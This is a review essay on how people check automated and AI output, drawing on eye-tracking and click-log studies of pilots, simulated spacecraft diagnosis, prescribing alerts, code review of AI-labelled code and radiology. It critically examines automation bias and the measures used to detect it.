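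Twelve people watched a simplified cockpit display for about 90 minutes. Four values, including speed and altitude, constantly drifted slightly. Every 8 to 92 seconds the autopilot made a larger change to one of them, and the participant had to judge whether the change was in the same direction as the previous large one. The researchers assumed that longer waits between large changes would make people disengage, and analysed eye movements in the last four seconds of each wait.

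After longer waits, people made fewer saccades and fewer but longer fixations. The effects were small. In the fitted model, people made about 10 per cent fewer saccades after a 92-second wait than after an 8-second one, and responded about a quarter of a second more slowly. The length of the wait had no clear effect on accuracy, which averaged 90 per cent. But the analysis excluded the roughly 10 per cent of trials in which people gave no answer, and those are the trials in which they are most likely to have missed the change.

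By the last part of the session, participants blinked about 60 per cent more often than at the start, and their blinks lasted longer. The researchers interpret this as falling vigilance. Fixations became shorter over the session, but they were longer after longer waits. These longer fixations, which occurred when people were also slower to respond, resemble those that Reichle and colleagues found in readers who had zoned out.

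The researchers also trained a classifier to predict from eye movements whether a response would be fast or slow. Its best accuracy was 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Gaze before the event contains some information about readiness, but far too little to detect when a particular person has stopped paying attention. The researchers also inferred disengagement from the waiting time. Participants may instead have learned to save effort by moving their eyes less when nothing was happening.

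### Gaze as an inverse measure of trust

If people look less at automation when they trust it more, researchers could estimate trust without interrupting them. In a driving-simulator experiment that supports this idea, 35 people did a visually demanding task while a highly automated car drove. Those who reported more trust in the automation monitored it less often, and monitoring also fell as trust rose over the session.

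The relationship between trust and checking is much less reliable when the situation changes. In their review of methods, *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) distinguish trust, an attitude that researchers can only infer, from the behaviour that expresses it. The model they use treats perceived risk as a separate component. Two workers may trust an AI system equally, yet one checks a summary because a mistake would cost a client millions, while the other doesn't because the summary is for a private note.

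Other demands on the eyes also affect where people look. Jarvis's pilots cut their dwell time on the attitude display by more than three-quarters when the autopilot was on. This doesn't necessarily mean they trusted the aircraft more, because their task had changed and the display had become less useful to them. Similarly, the equal spread of gaze in the three-display experiment may reflect equal trust, as Foroughi and colleagues think, but participants might also have failed to learn which display was worst, or scanned the screen out of habit.

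Where people look can also affect how much they trust the automation. In the near-perfect automation experiment, trust fell among people who detected a failure and rose among those who didn't. A person who is looking elsewhere when the automation fails will probably miss the failure and trust the automation more afterward. Little looking then goes with high trust in the data, even if trust had no influence on where that person looked.

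Looking longer at AI text can be a sign of more trust. Drivers who monitor a car's automation mostly watch the road, which gives them independent evidence of whether it is driving well. Someone reading an AI summary of a contract is looking at the output itself. A worker who trusts the summary completely may read every line closely to use it, while a sceptical colleague may skim it and go straight to the contract. Time spent looking at the contract would be a better measure, with more time indicating less trust, provided that the worker had no other reason to read it.

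### Moving instruments and finished answers

Someone who reads AI summaries all day is in much the same position as a pilot watching an autopilot, because errors are rare and other work is waiting. Expertise may not protect them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency in both novices and experts, and concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Like the pilots who accepted a wrong mode label, a reader could look straight at "30 days" and accept it, particularly if everything around it looks normal.

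The largest difference between monitoring instruments and checking a summary is timing. An instrument failure starts at a specific time, so researchers can use the minute before it to measure normal monitoring. An error in a summary is there from the beginning, so analysis of the gaze record should start when the reader has seen both the wrong figure and the evidence against it. Many readers never see both, and researchers should count them separately from those who did and still accepted the summary.

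Pilots also get feedback that people checking documents don't. The pilots who overlooked the wrong mode found out when their aircraft failed to descend, but a worker may learn of a wrong notice period only when a supplier rejects the notice months later. Pilots can cross-check with one eye movement because altitude and speed are right beside the mode labels, while the worker has to find the contract, open it and search for the clause. That extra effort probably makes checking rarer, but it also makes checks easier to record, since a computer can log the click that opens the document without eye tracking.

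## Logs of what people opened before accepting a wrong diagnosis

Some experiments on automated advice hide each piece of evidence until the participant clicks on it, so the log shows what each person opened and when.

This click-to-reveal method needs no camera, calibration or minimum fixation time, but it may change the behaviour it measures. A click takes more effort than a glance, so people may check less than they would with everything in view. Hiding the evidence also prevents people from using peripheral vision, which helped participants in the dial experiments. The log shows only that information was on the screen, while an eye tracker would also record whether the person's gaze landed on it.

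### A spacecraft with hidden gauges

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology has used the method with AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a version that keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until something breaks, such as a valve that leaks or sticks. An alarm then comes on, and participants have to find the cause and order the right repair. They also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

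An automated aid diagnoses the fault. To check its diagnosis, the participant clicks on a tank, a flow meter or a graph of recent values, and the reading appears for ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough for most faults. For the hardest, the participant must also intervene in the system and see how it responds.

The researchers worked out which readings each diagnosis requires. A participant's score is the share of these readings they open between the alarm and the repair order. Someone who opens three of the four required readings scores 0.75, however many other readings they open. This is the kind of benchmark Moray and Inagaki wanted, although it defines complete verification rather than how much checking is worth the time.

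The researchers measured the time from the alarm to the repair order and the average time per reading opened. They didn't use the length of each view because every reading stays up for ten seconds, regardless of how long anyone studies it.

### Checking habits before the aid failed

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published an early experiment of this kind in 2008, with 24 participants. Those who saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, 21 per cent of participants followed it. Manzey and colleagues report that the participants who followed it had generally checked too little before then as well.

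*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a companion study by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, showed the habit more clearly. Of its 23 participants, 74 per cent followed a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. During the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, these participants had opened 49 per cent of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89 per cent for those who later caught the error. Noticing the error can't have caused this difference, because participants opened these readings before the error occurred. But only six people caught it, and people who check thoroughly may also understand the system better.

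The aid also failed to raise an alarm for two faults. People who noticed the first one had not checked measurably more beforehand than people who missed it.

In training, half of Bahner and colleagues' participants saw the aid miss two of ten faults. This half later opened about 19 readings a minute while no alarm was on, compared with 14 for the others, but checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly. So they seem to have trusted its alarms and diagnoses separately. Foroughi and colleagues concluded the opposite about people watching three displays of unequal reliability. Feedback may explain the difference, since Bahner and colleagues told participants after each training unit how well they had detected the faults.

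### Eleven people who had opened everything

For their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students and divided them into four groups of 14. One group diagnosed faults unaided. The other three groups had an aid that named the fault, an aid that also listed what to do, or an aid that did it once the participant confirmed. The researchers told everyone with an aid that it was imperfect and that they should check its diagnoses. In the main session, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it got one wrong.

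Eighteen of the 42 people with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the evidence was clear enough to diagnose the fault for people who had to rely on it.

Only seven of the 18 had left a necessary reading unopened, and the other 11 had opened everything they needed to refute the diagnosis. People who followed the aid and people who caught its error did not differ significantly in the share of necessary readings they opened. This may be because nearly everyone opened almost all of them. The average share was 93.5 per cent while the aid was right, which leaves little room for careful people to score higher than careless ones.

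Participants opened fewer readings over time, dropping only those that were useful but not essential. They had mostly learned what they could skip, but an analyst who counted all clicks might have mistaken this for growing complacency. Participants also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary steps when a diagnosis required two readings, and 91.1 per cent when they also had to intervene in the system.

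Total time did not predict errors well. Participants whose aid carried out the repair ordered correct repairs after about 21 seconds, compared with 28 seconds for those using the other two aids. Yet five of the 14 people in the faster group followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with six and seven in the slower groups. Part of the time difference may come from the interface, because confirming a plan takes less work than choosing a repair from a menu.

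### Why the people who caught the error slowed down

People who caught the error and people who followed it spent about the same average time per reading until the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. On that fault, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, while those who followed it kept to their usual pace.

If people caught the error because they habitually read slowly, they should already have been slower before the wrong diagnosis. The pattern fits the explanation that they looked longer because they noticed a reading that contradicted the diagnosis and stopped to examine it. Those who rejected the diagnosis also had to work out the real fault before ordering a repair, while the others could act on the aid's answer.

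Still, longer looking may have helped. Some participants might have caught the error because they happened to be more attentive on that fault, which an average over the earlier faults wouldn't reveal. Or an odd reading may have made them suspicious, and the extra seconds made them sure. The times of individual clicks could narrow this down by showing whether people slowed down only after opening the reading that contradicted the aid.

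Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 people who had opened everything had looked at the information without taking it in. They reasoned that people who had noticed a contradiction and considered it would have taken longer. But someone who trusts the aid could dismiss an odd reading quickly, and the researchers accepted that their data didn't show which explanation was right.

### Asking people what they had just seen

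Their second experiment, with 88 students, stopped the simulation as soon as the participant accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. The students then had to report which diagnosis the aid had given, which readings they had opened and how the critical readings related to each other. In an earlier paper on the experiment, *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey combine these answers with the click log to define three routes to a commission error. Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis.

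| Route | Click log | Student's report | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | at least one necessary reading unopened | not needed to classify the error | 6 |
| Looking without seeing | all necessary readings opened | evidence against the diagnosis missing or wrong | 4 |
| Discounting | all necessary readings opened | evidence against the diagnosis correct | 1 |

Three of the four students in the middle row said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. The fourth couldn't recall how two readings related, although the log showed he had opened both. The student who discounted the evidence could report all of it but gave no clear reason for following the aid. All but four of the 77 students who caught the error could recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

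The difference between four out of five and four out of 77 is striking, but one of those groups had only five people. The logs also recorded clicks, not gaze, so the students might have opened a gauge and turned to the carbon dioxide task before reading it. The study of pilots used an eye tracker, which confirmed that they looked at the wrong mode label.

Some may also have read the gauge and forgotten the reading. The questions came straight after the decision, which limits forgetting, but students who rejected the diagnosis had just used the readings as evidence against it, so they had more reason to remember them than students who accepted it. The wrong diagnosis also implied a "standard level", so the three students could have misread the gauge, or forgotten the reading and given the answer the aid led them to expect.

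A better comparison would be with students who opened everything and accepted a correct diagnosis. If these students often forgot the readings too, poor recall would be weak evidence of looking without seeing. The recall questions would have to cover details that the diagnosis didn't imply, since otherwise students could guess the answers from the diagnosis.

The second experiment also tested whether an early failure makes people more careful. Half of the students met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and only two of these 44 followed the one at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. There is only indirect evidence that more thorough checking explains this difference. The researchers compared checking in the groups that worked with the aid for two hours, where students who had met an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings and the others opened 92 per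 cent. But these groups made almost the same number of errors, two out of 22 with an early failure and three out of 22 without. Most of the benefit came from the groups that worked for half an hour, where none of the 22 students who had met an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with six of the other 22.

In the two-hour groups, students' trust in the aid fell after the early failure and slowly recovered as it gave correct diagnoses, but they kept checking nearly everything. Their decision times did not differ significantly from those of students who hadn't seen a failure.

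### Drug references and prescribing errors

Doctors do a more familiar version of the task when they use prescribing software, because they can check its safety alerts by opening a drug reference. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students in their final two years prescribed drugs for fictional patients. Each case listed three or eight drugs, one of which was unsafe as requested. In some cases the software correctly warned about that drug. In others it missed the unsafe drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one, and a third set had no alerts. The students knew that alerts could be wrong and that they should trust the drug reference if the two conflicted.

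Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used the logs to compare students who had opened the drug's reference with those who hadn't. They counted a decision as wrong if a student prescribed an unsafe drug or, after a false alarm, left out a safe one.

| Situation | Opened the reference | Wrong decision after opening it | Wrong decision without opening it |
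|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drug, no alerts in use | 47% | 35% | 58% |
| Unsafe drug, correct alert | 44% | 8% | 9% |
| Unsafe drug, alert missing | 15% | 46% | 83% |
| Safe drug, false alarm | 49% | 46% | 83% |

When alerts were faulty, students who opened the reference made far fewer errors, though nearly half of those students still decided wrongly. Lyell and colleagues think less checking very likely caused more errors. But the students chose which references to open, and those who already suspected a drug may have been more likely both to look it up and to reject it.

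Changes in opening explain only part of the harm from missing alerts. Students prescribed the unsafe drug in 77 per cent of these cases, compared with 47 per cent when no alerts were in use. Suppose they had opened the reference as rarely as they did with missing alerts, but had otherwise decided as well as they did with no alerts in use. They would then have been wrong 54 per cent of the time:

0.154 × 35.4 + 0.846 × 57.5 ≈ 54

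On this estimate, opening fewer references accounts for 7 of the 30 percentage points. A similar calculation using the error rates from the cases with missing alerts gives about 12. Either way, most of the increase came from worse decisions among students whose logs looked the same. Perhaps they assumed a drug was safe because no alert appeared, and so thought less about it. A separate analysis of the same experiment supports this idea, since it found that students who prescribed unsafe drugs had a lower cognitive load than those who caught the problem.

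The log also recorded how long references stayed open. Among cases in which students opened at least one, those who prescribed the unsafe drug had spent 24.7 per cent of the task time on references, and those who didn't had spent 28.4 per cent. After false alarms, the figures were 23.6 per cent for students who wrongly left out the safe drug and 29.7 per cent for those who kept it. The number of drugs had a larger effect, with references taking up 33.6 per cent of the time with three drugs and 19.5 per cent with eight, although students made errors about equally often in both cases.

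Part of the difference for unsafe drugs could arise because a student who spots the danger may not write that order, which shortens the task and raises the share of it spent reading. In a task of 165 seconds, the median for three drugs, 40 seconds of reading is 24 per cent. If the student skips an order that takes 20 seconds to write, the same reading is 28 per cent. This applies less to false alarms, because the alert appeared only after the student had entered the order, and keeping the drug meant giving a reason. But the measure covers every reference the student opened, and it includes any time spent rereading after noticing a problem.

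We can also learn less from a click in this experiment than from one in AutoCAMS. An AutoCAMS click revealed a single gauge or graph, whereas a click here opened a whole article about a drug, in which the student still had to find the relevant warning. An eye tracker could show whether the student's gaze reached that warning.

The reasons students typed when they overrode an alert sometimes show how they interpreted the evidence. One student who rejected a false alarm wrote that the drug information listed no interaction, which is good evidence that the student had compared the two. Students who overrode correct alerts often wrote that the patient regularly took the drug, so they had apparently seen the warning and discounted it.

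## Eye tracking in code review, from human-written to AI-labelled code

In code review, programmers read someone else's code and look for mistakes, often without running it. Like the medical students with their drug references, they have to find the part of a text that matters. Code suits eye tracking because most programs have one statement per line, so software can convert gaze positions into a list of the lines someone looked at. Experimenters can also put an error in a single line and check whether the reviewer looked at it.

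### A first scan of the whole program

In 2006, Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues reported an early experiment of this kind in *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement*. Five graduate students reviewed six C programs, each with 12 to 23 lines and one logical error. One program was meant to add the whole numbers from 1 to n, but it stopped one number early because its loop condition was "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". The students were told what each program should do, knew that it contained exactly one error, and had five minutes to find it.

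The students usually read quickly through the whole program and then concentrated on a few parts. They looked at 72.8 per cent of the lines in the first 30 per cent of the review time. The researchers called this opening pass the scan and timed it from the start of the review until the student had looked at 80 per cent of the non-blank lines. To allow for slow readers, they divided each scan time by the student's own average, and did the same with the time to find the error. A student who averages 30 seconds per scan but takes 45 on one program scores 1.5 for that program.

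Students found errors faster in the reviews where they had scanned for longer. *Exploiting Eye Movements for Evaluating Reviewer's Performance in Software Review* (Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues, 2007), a fuller analysis of the same experiment, gives a correlation of −0.57 between scan time and finding time, so scan time accounts for about a third of the variation in finding time. If the two were unrelated, a correlation this strong would appear in about one in 500 such samples (p = 0.002). After short scans, students sometimes took 2.5 times their average to find the error. One student scanned a prime-number program in half the usual time and never found the reversed condition that swapped its two possible answers.

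Uwano and colleagues think a careful scan gives reviewers a list of suspicious places, while those who rush get stuck on harmless lines. But their measure of scan time can include time after the student noticed the error. A student who spots the wrong loop condition halfway down, and works through it before reading on, would find the error quickly but have a long scan only because finding the error lengthened it.

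Differences between the programs could also produce the correlation. Dividing by each student's average removes differences between students but not between programs. If the programs that took longest to read contained the easiest errors, longer scans would coincide with faster detection, and with six programs this could easily happen by chance. After the researchers discarded three of the 30 reviews because of poor tracking, the remaining 27 came from only five people, so the p-value overstates how certain the result is.

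*An eye-tracking study on the role of scan time* (Sharif, Falcone and Maletic, 2012) revisited the question in a replication, and other researchers have since seen the opening scan in many code reviews. The scan seems to be common, though that doesn't mean it is useful. An experimenter could test whether it helps by telling some reviewers to read the whole program before examining any line and letting others start wherever they like.

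Uwano and colleagues also used the recordings in interviews. When students saw only the code, they described general strategies, such as running the program in their heads with an example value. When they saw a replay of their own gaze, they explained how they had read individual lines. One had checked a declaration to see a variable's initial value, and another had passed over an input line because it was written in the usual way. A reviewer may therefore look at a line only briefly because they have reasonably judged that it is probably fine, and dwell time alone would not show this. However, the students might have made up some of these reasons afterwards.

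### Time on the faulty line

Time spent on the faulty line should predict detection better than time spent scanning the program. In *Recognizing eye tracking traits for source code review*, Chandrika, Amudha and Sudarsan (2018) compared people with and without programming skills in an industrial setting and found significant differences in gaze. They list good coverage of the code and attention to error lines and comments among the traits a reviewer needs. According to Khojah and colleagues, the study also found that fixation time on buggy code correlated with the number of bugs found.

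We would expect this relationship if looking helps, but skill could also explain it. A skilled programmer may both recognise which line deserves attention and understand what is wrong with it. Total looking time for the whole review would also include time spent examining a bug after noticing it. The length of the first visit to a faulty line would be a cleaner measure, because most of that visit usually comes before the reviewer has decided anything.

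Real bugs are also much harder to find than an error in a 20-line program. In *Human Attention During Localization* (2025), 11 programmers each spent 1.5 to 2 hours looking for up to six memory bugs from three large C programs. The researchers recorded gaze, success, time and self-rated attentiveness. With at most 66 searches from 11 people who probably differ a great deal, even a strong relationship between gaze and success would be hard to measure precisely.

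### The same code under different labels

Dwell times are also hard to compare across different pieces of code, because some statements take longer to read. Abid, Bryant and colleagues studied whether dwell time depended on the type of code element and the number of visits to it, with five experts and 13 novices. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing everyone the same code and changing only what they say about it.

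In 2020, Bertram and colleagues gave reviewers patches, small code changes that fix a bug. Automatic repair tools had written all the patches, but the researchers labelled some as human-written. Khojah and colleagues report that reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when the label named a machine. A test runs the code and compares the result with the expected one, so looking at tests is closer to verification than rereading the patch. Measuring only how long reviewers looked at the patch would have missed this shift, and might have made them seem less careful with code labelled as machine-written.

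Reviewers in Bertram's study also preferred the patches they believed people had written, and mentioned their readability and style. Reviewers in a study by Huang and colleagues were less likely to accept pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that seemed to come from machines. So a label can change a reviewer's verdict as well as their gaze, and a higher rejection rate doesn't show that reviewers found more errors.

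Labels unrelated to AI can also make people look longer. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked 37 students to review six patches for a charting program. They varied whether the bug report gave the patch high or low priority and whether it named a senior or junior author.

| Average per review | High priority | Low priority | Senior author | Junior author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
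| Task time | 449 s | 406 s | 429 s | 420 s |
| Total fixation time | 271 s | 236 s | 257 s | 252 s |
| Correct answers | 70% | 63% | 68% | 65% |

Fixation time was 15 per cent longer for high-priority patches, which was statistically significant. Accuracy was seven percentage points higher, which was not. If the 222 reviews were independent and split evenly between the two labels, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of five points to a gain of 19, so looking longer may have helped quite a lot or not at all.

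The students rated the high-priority patches as better overall, although the same patches carried both labels, so distrust doesn't seem to explain why they looked longer. They spent more visual effort on the relevant tests for high-priority patches and on the relevant program code for low-priority ones. The author's seniority barely changed total looking time, but it did change which parts the students focused on.

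### Repairing Copilot's mistakes

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java projects containing code that an AI had actually written. The AI was GitHub Copilot, which can write code from a description in a comment. The researchers tried different prompts until Copilot itself produced suitable errors, such as a zoo program that gave a lion feathers. Participants had 20 minutes to repair each project, and could run the code and ask Copilot for help.

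Half of the participants knew that Copilot had written the code. Of the 14 who didn't, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised. The two groups differed as follows, with times and counts averaged per project.

| Measure | Told | Not told | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors repaired | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.042 |
| Total fixation time | 254 s | 207 s | 0.050 |
| Mean fixation duration | 493 ms | 438 ms | 0.090 |
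| Time reading the instructions | 49 s | 67 s | 0.029 |
| Searches and jumps to trace code | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Uses of Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.042 |

Several of these differences would not meet the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and with this many comparisons a few may be due to chance. The mean fixations are about twice as long as those in ordinary reading, probably because the researchers grouped the gaze on a single code token, such as a variable name, and counted it only if it lasted more than 200 ms.

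Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the higher repair rate is evidence that knowing the code's origin helped, though not necessarily by making people look longer. The informed group repaired about 1.6 more of the 12 errors per person and looked at the screen for about 143 seconds more over the three projects, or roughly 90 extra seconds per extra repair. People have to look at code while correcting it, so the extra repairs could account for all of the difference in fixation time. The informed group also used Copilot almost twice as often, which may have supplied some of the corrections.

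The gaze transitions reveal more about how people checked. Participants in both groups often looked back and forth between the code and the comments, which contained most of the prompts given to Copilot. One participant said they had to match the code to the prompt. This checks the code against a specification, but it can miss errors if the prompt leaves something out. For example, Copilot's prompt for the lion asked only for a constructor that takes a name, while the correct default values were in the separate instructions. The informed group spent less time reading those instructions but still repaired more errors overall.

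The experiment dates from an early period of AI coding, and 20 of the 28 participants had never used Copilot. Participants called one obvious mistake, a lion with feathers, ridiculous. Current models make such mistakes much less often, so reviewers now more often have to find errors in code that looks sensible.

### Human-written code with an AI label

Khojah and colleagues used the labelling method with professional reviewers. Their 32 participants came from 20 software organisations and had seven years of experience on average. Each reviewed four pull requests, with up to ten minutes for each. Every pull request was a single Python file of about 77 lines, which the researchers adapted from open-source code written before ChatGPT and Copilot came out.

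The researchers marked off seven segments of two to 25 lines as areas of interest. Some participants saw a segment labelled as generated by a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, while others saw the same segment without a label. Each participant saw two files with labels and two without, in one of eight orders. In the briefing, participants learned that their imaginary company allowed AI-generated code as long as the programmer labelled it.

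The label increased total fixation time. Its coefficient in the statistical model, which uses a logarithmic scale, was 0.33 (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.56). By itself, this coefficient means about 39 per cent more time (e^0.33 ≈ 1.39), with an interval from 9 to 75 per cent. The effect varied between segments. Participants took about five seconds longer on a six-line segment that otherwise took 15 seconds, and 15 seconds, or 60 per cent, longer on a 25-line segment. The difference was mostly negligible on segments that took less than 20 seconds.

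Khojah and colleagues conclude that the label adds more time as code gets more complex. This is true in seconds, but a constant percentage increase would produce much the same pattern, since 39 per cent adds two seconds to a five-second segment and nearly ten to a 25-second one. The larger percentage increase on the longest segment suggests that complexity has an additional effect, but the estimates for individual segments are uncertain because reviewers differ so much in speed.

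In the interviews, some participants explained why complex code might matter. A game developer said that a person probably has a reason for writing strangely complex code, but the same code from an AI immediately looks odd. Others expected AI to make more mistakes in longer code. So at least some of the extra time probably came from what reviewers believed about AI.

### Where the extra seconds may have come from

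The label gave the name of a tool, a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The researchers highlighted both the label and the code segment in colour. If the area of interest included the label, reading the label would count as reviewing the code.

Khojah and colleagues don't say whether the measured area included the label, but their figures suggest that it didn't. They list one segment, a temperature conversion function, as five lines long, which matches the code without its label. Their gaze plots also show the prompt and the code as separate areas. A ten-word prompt takes about 2.5 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so including it should have added noticeable time to even the shortest segments, but the label made little difference there. Tracker error, which a later section covers, could still place some gaze on the label inside the measured area.

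Even if the area contained only code, the label could have increased looking time in other ways. Only labelled segments had highlighting and a prompt. Highlighting draws the eye whoever wrote the code, and reviewers may look back at the code more often to compare it with the prompt. A fairer control would highlight the same segment and add an equally long note with a human author's name and the request they worked from. Any remaining difference would come from the belief that an AI wrote the code.

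Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code. Seven used it as documentation to help them understand the code, and generally read it first, then kept their eyes on the code. Two used it both ways. One engineer who compared the prompt with the code asked in a review comment whether a mismatch between them was intentional.

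Reviewers also differed in what they looked for. Twelve of the 32 said they applied different criteria to labelled code. Those with more trust in AI tended to look for poor style and inconsistency, while those with less trust checked the logic. Khojah and colleagues found no gaze pattern that consistently separated people who changed their criteria from people who didn't. Two reviewers might therefore spend ten seconds on the same line, one judging the variable names and the other working out whether the result is correct, and only the second would be likely to catch a logical error.

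One test manager said they trusted AI-generated code more than human-written code and would pay it little attention unless they had time to spare. Yet they spent longer on the two labelled files than on the two unlabelled ones. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one person and the files differed in content, but it is a reason for caution about treating long viewing times as a sign of distrust.

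Reviewers might also have taken the extra time from other code. The analysis covers only the seven segments, and reviewers had a ten-minute limit for each file. If someone spent 15 more seconds on a labelled segment and 15 fewer on the lines below it, the label would have moved attention without increasing it. This matters for companies that label AI code, because most files contain both labelled and unlabelled code, and the unlabelled code can be wrong too.

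### Saccade length as a sign of thoroughness

Khojah and colleagues based the "same scrutiny" in their title, *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, on a second measure, saccade length, treating short jumps as a sign of close reading. The label made almost no difference to saccades within the segments, which averaged about 85 to 110 pixels. The coefficient was 0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10, so for a typical jump of 100 pixels the true effect is probably between 7 pixels shorter and 11 pixels longer. Bertram and colleagues had also found no significant difference, with saccades of around 100 pixels.

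This is good evidence that reviewers didn't switch from skimming to close reading when they saw the label. It is much weaker evidence that they checked the code equally thoroughly, because average saccade length doesn't depend on how many times someone reads the code. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 fixations of 250 ms on the 25-line segment, for a total of 25 seconds, with saccades averaging 100 pixels. If the reviewer then rereads the harder parts with another 60 fixations and similar saccades, total fixation time rises to 40 seconds and the average saccade stays at 100 pixels. These numbers match the study's result for that segment, but most people would call the rereading extra scrutiny.

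Careful reading of code can also require long jumps. In the experiment by Uwano and colleagues, students looked back at the declarations of about half the variables soon after first seeing them. Most of Khojah's participants said they read from top to bottom and followed calls to other functions as they came across them. Someone who checks what a function does may have to jump 30 lines, while someone who reads every line in order without thinking makes only short jumps. An analysis of saccades within the segment also won't count jumps that leave it, so a reviewer who compares the code with its prompt could score the same as one who never looks at the prompt.

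The minimum fixation duration also affects saccade length. If three consecutive fixations fall in a straight line, 50 pixels apart, and the middle one lasts 180 ms, the study's 200 ms minimum removes it, and two jumps of 50 pixels become one of 100. Since the researchers used the same minimum with and without the label, this shouldn't bias the comparison much unless the label changed how long fixations lasted. But it makes the pixel values hard to compare with those from studies that keep shorter fixations.

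Other measures would describe thoroughness better, such as the share of lines the reviewer looked at, the number of passes through the segment, and shifts of gaze to the prompt or to a function's definition. A reviewer could still score highly on all of these and miss the error, so studies should test the measures against whether reviewers find it.

### Gaze and errors caught in AI-written code

Khojah and colleagues could not run that test because they didn't score detection, so we don't know whether the extra 15 seconds on the longest segment helped anyone find a fault. They put faults in all four files, such as wrong variables and wrong function calls, but only to make the reviews realistic. They also told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed, which may have made them less eager to search for errors than they would be at work.

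Two recent studies tracked programmers' eyes as they worked with an AI assistant, but neither set out to measure how closely they checked its output. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, recorded students' eyes, brain activity, skin conductance and heart rate while they programmed with and without AI. Students blinked more often with AI, but only in the second task, and a brain-activity measure of mental engagement was lower with AI, but only in the first. The researchers interpret both as signs that students left some of the thinking to the AI. The extra blinking could also reflect a different mix of reading, typing and waiting for answers. The team scored overall performance, and blink rate doesn't show whether a student examined a particular line of AI code. *GazeCopilot* (2025) feeds programmers'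 gaze data into the prompts for an assistant, to help them understand code and make it more readable.

Of the experiments in this section, only the one by Tang and colleagues relates gaze to the errors people caught in an AI assistant's code, and the relationship is very weak. They define their measure as time spent on code divided by time spent on comments, and report 0.233 for the informed group and 0.179 for the others. By that definition, people spent four to six times as long on the comments as on the code they were repairing, which is hard to believe. Tang and colleagues also conclude that the informed group paid more attention to the prompts, which makes sense only if the ratio is comment time divided by code time.

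Whichever way round it is, the ratio's correlation with repair success was 0.103 (p = 0.066), so it accounts for about one per cent of the variation. A correlation that small needs roughly 320 observations to give this p-value. 28 people and 12 errors make 336 combinations, so the analysis seems to have treated each person's 12 repairs as independent. They aren't, because good programmers repair more of the errors, so the true uncertainty is larger. The ratio also includes the time after someone noticed an error.

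No eye-tracking experiment described here shows that programmers who look longer at AI-written code catch more of its errors. Khojah's recordings could provide a first test for code labelled as AI-written, although people wrote it. Participants typed comments on each pull request and chose whether to approve it or ask for changes, so someone could still use the comments to count the seeded faults each reviewer found. Every labelled segment also has an unlabelled version, so they could compare how often reviewers found the same fault with and without the label.

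## Eye tracking of clinicians who read images and weigh AI advice

Researchers have tracked radiologists' eyes since the 1970s to find out why they miss abnormalities, so they know much more about how missed errors relate to where people look in radiology than in code review. Most of the early work involved no AI, but it is still relevant because a tumour on an X-ray has a fixed position, like a faulty line of code, and an eye tracker can show whether the reader looked there.

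### Three ways to miss a nodule

In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded clinicians' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for nodules, small round spots that can be an early sign of lung cancer. They sorted the missed nodules by how long the clinician had looked at them. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) report the thresholds in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. The 1978 study counted a look if the gaze came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, about three centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away, and used 600 ms to separate short looks from long ones.

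| Class | Gaze on the missed nodule | Presumed failure | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | none | the reader never looked there | 30% |
| Recognition error | under 600 ms | the reader looked but didn't pick the nodule out from its background | 25% |
| Decision error | over 600 ms | the reader picked it out and judged it harmless | 45% |

The clinicians had therefore looked at about 70 per cent of the nodules they missed. A recognition error means looking without seeing, and a decision error resembles the way people discounted evidence in the spacecraft experiment. But the eye-tracking data support only the second column of the table. The third depends on the assumption that people linger on a spot because something about it has caught their attention.

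Later researchers have criticised the thresholds. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review of searches with several targets, points out that a single cut-off may misclassify misses because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. It describes a study in which Berbaum and colleagues classified misses by what radiologists said as they searched, instead of by dwell time. Fewer of the misses then counted as decision errors. But talking also reduced the number of misses, so the radiologists may have been searching differently.

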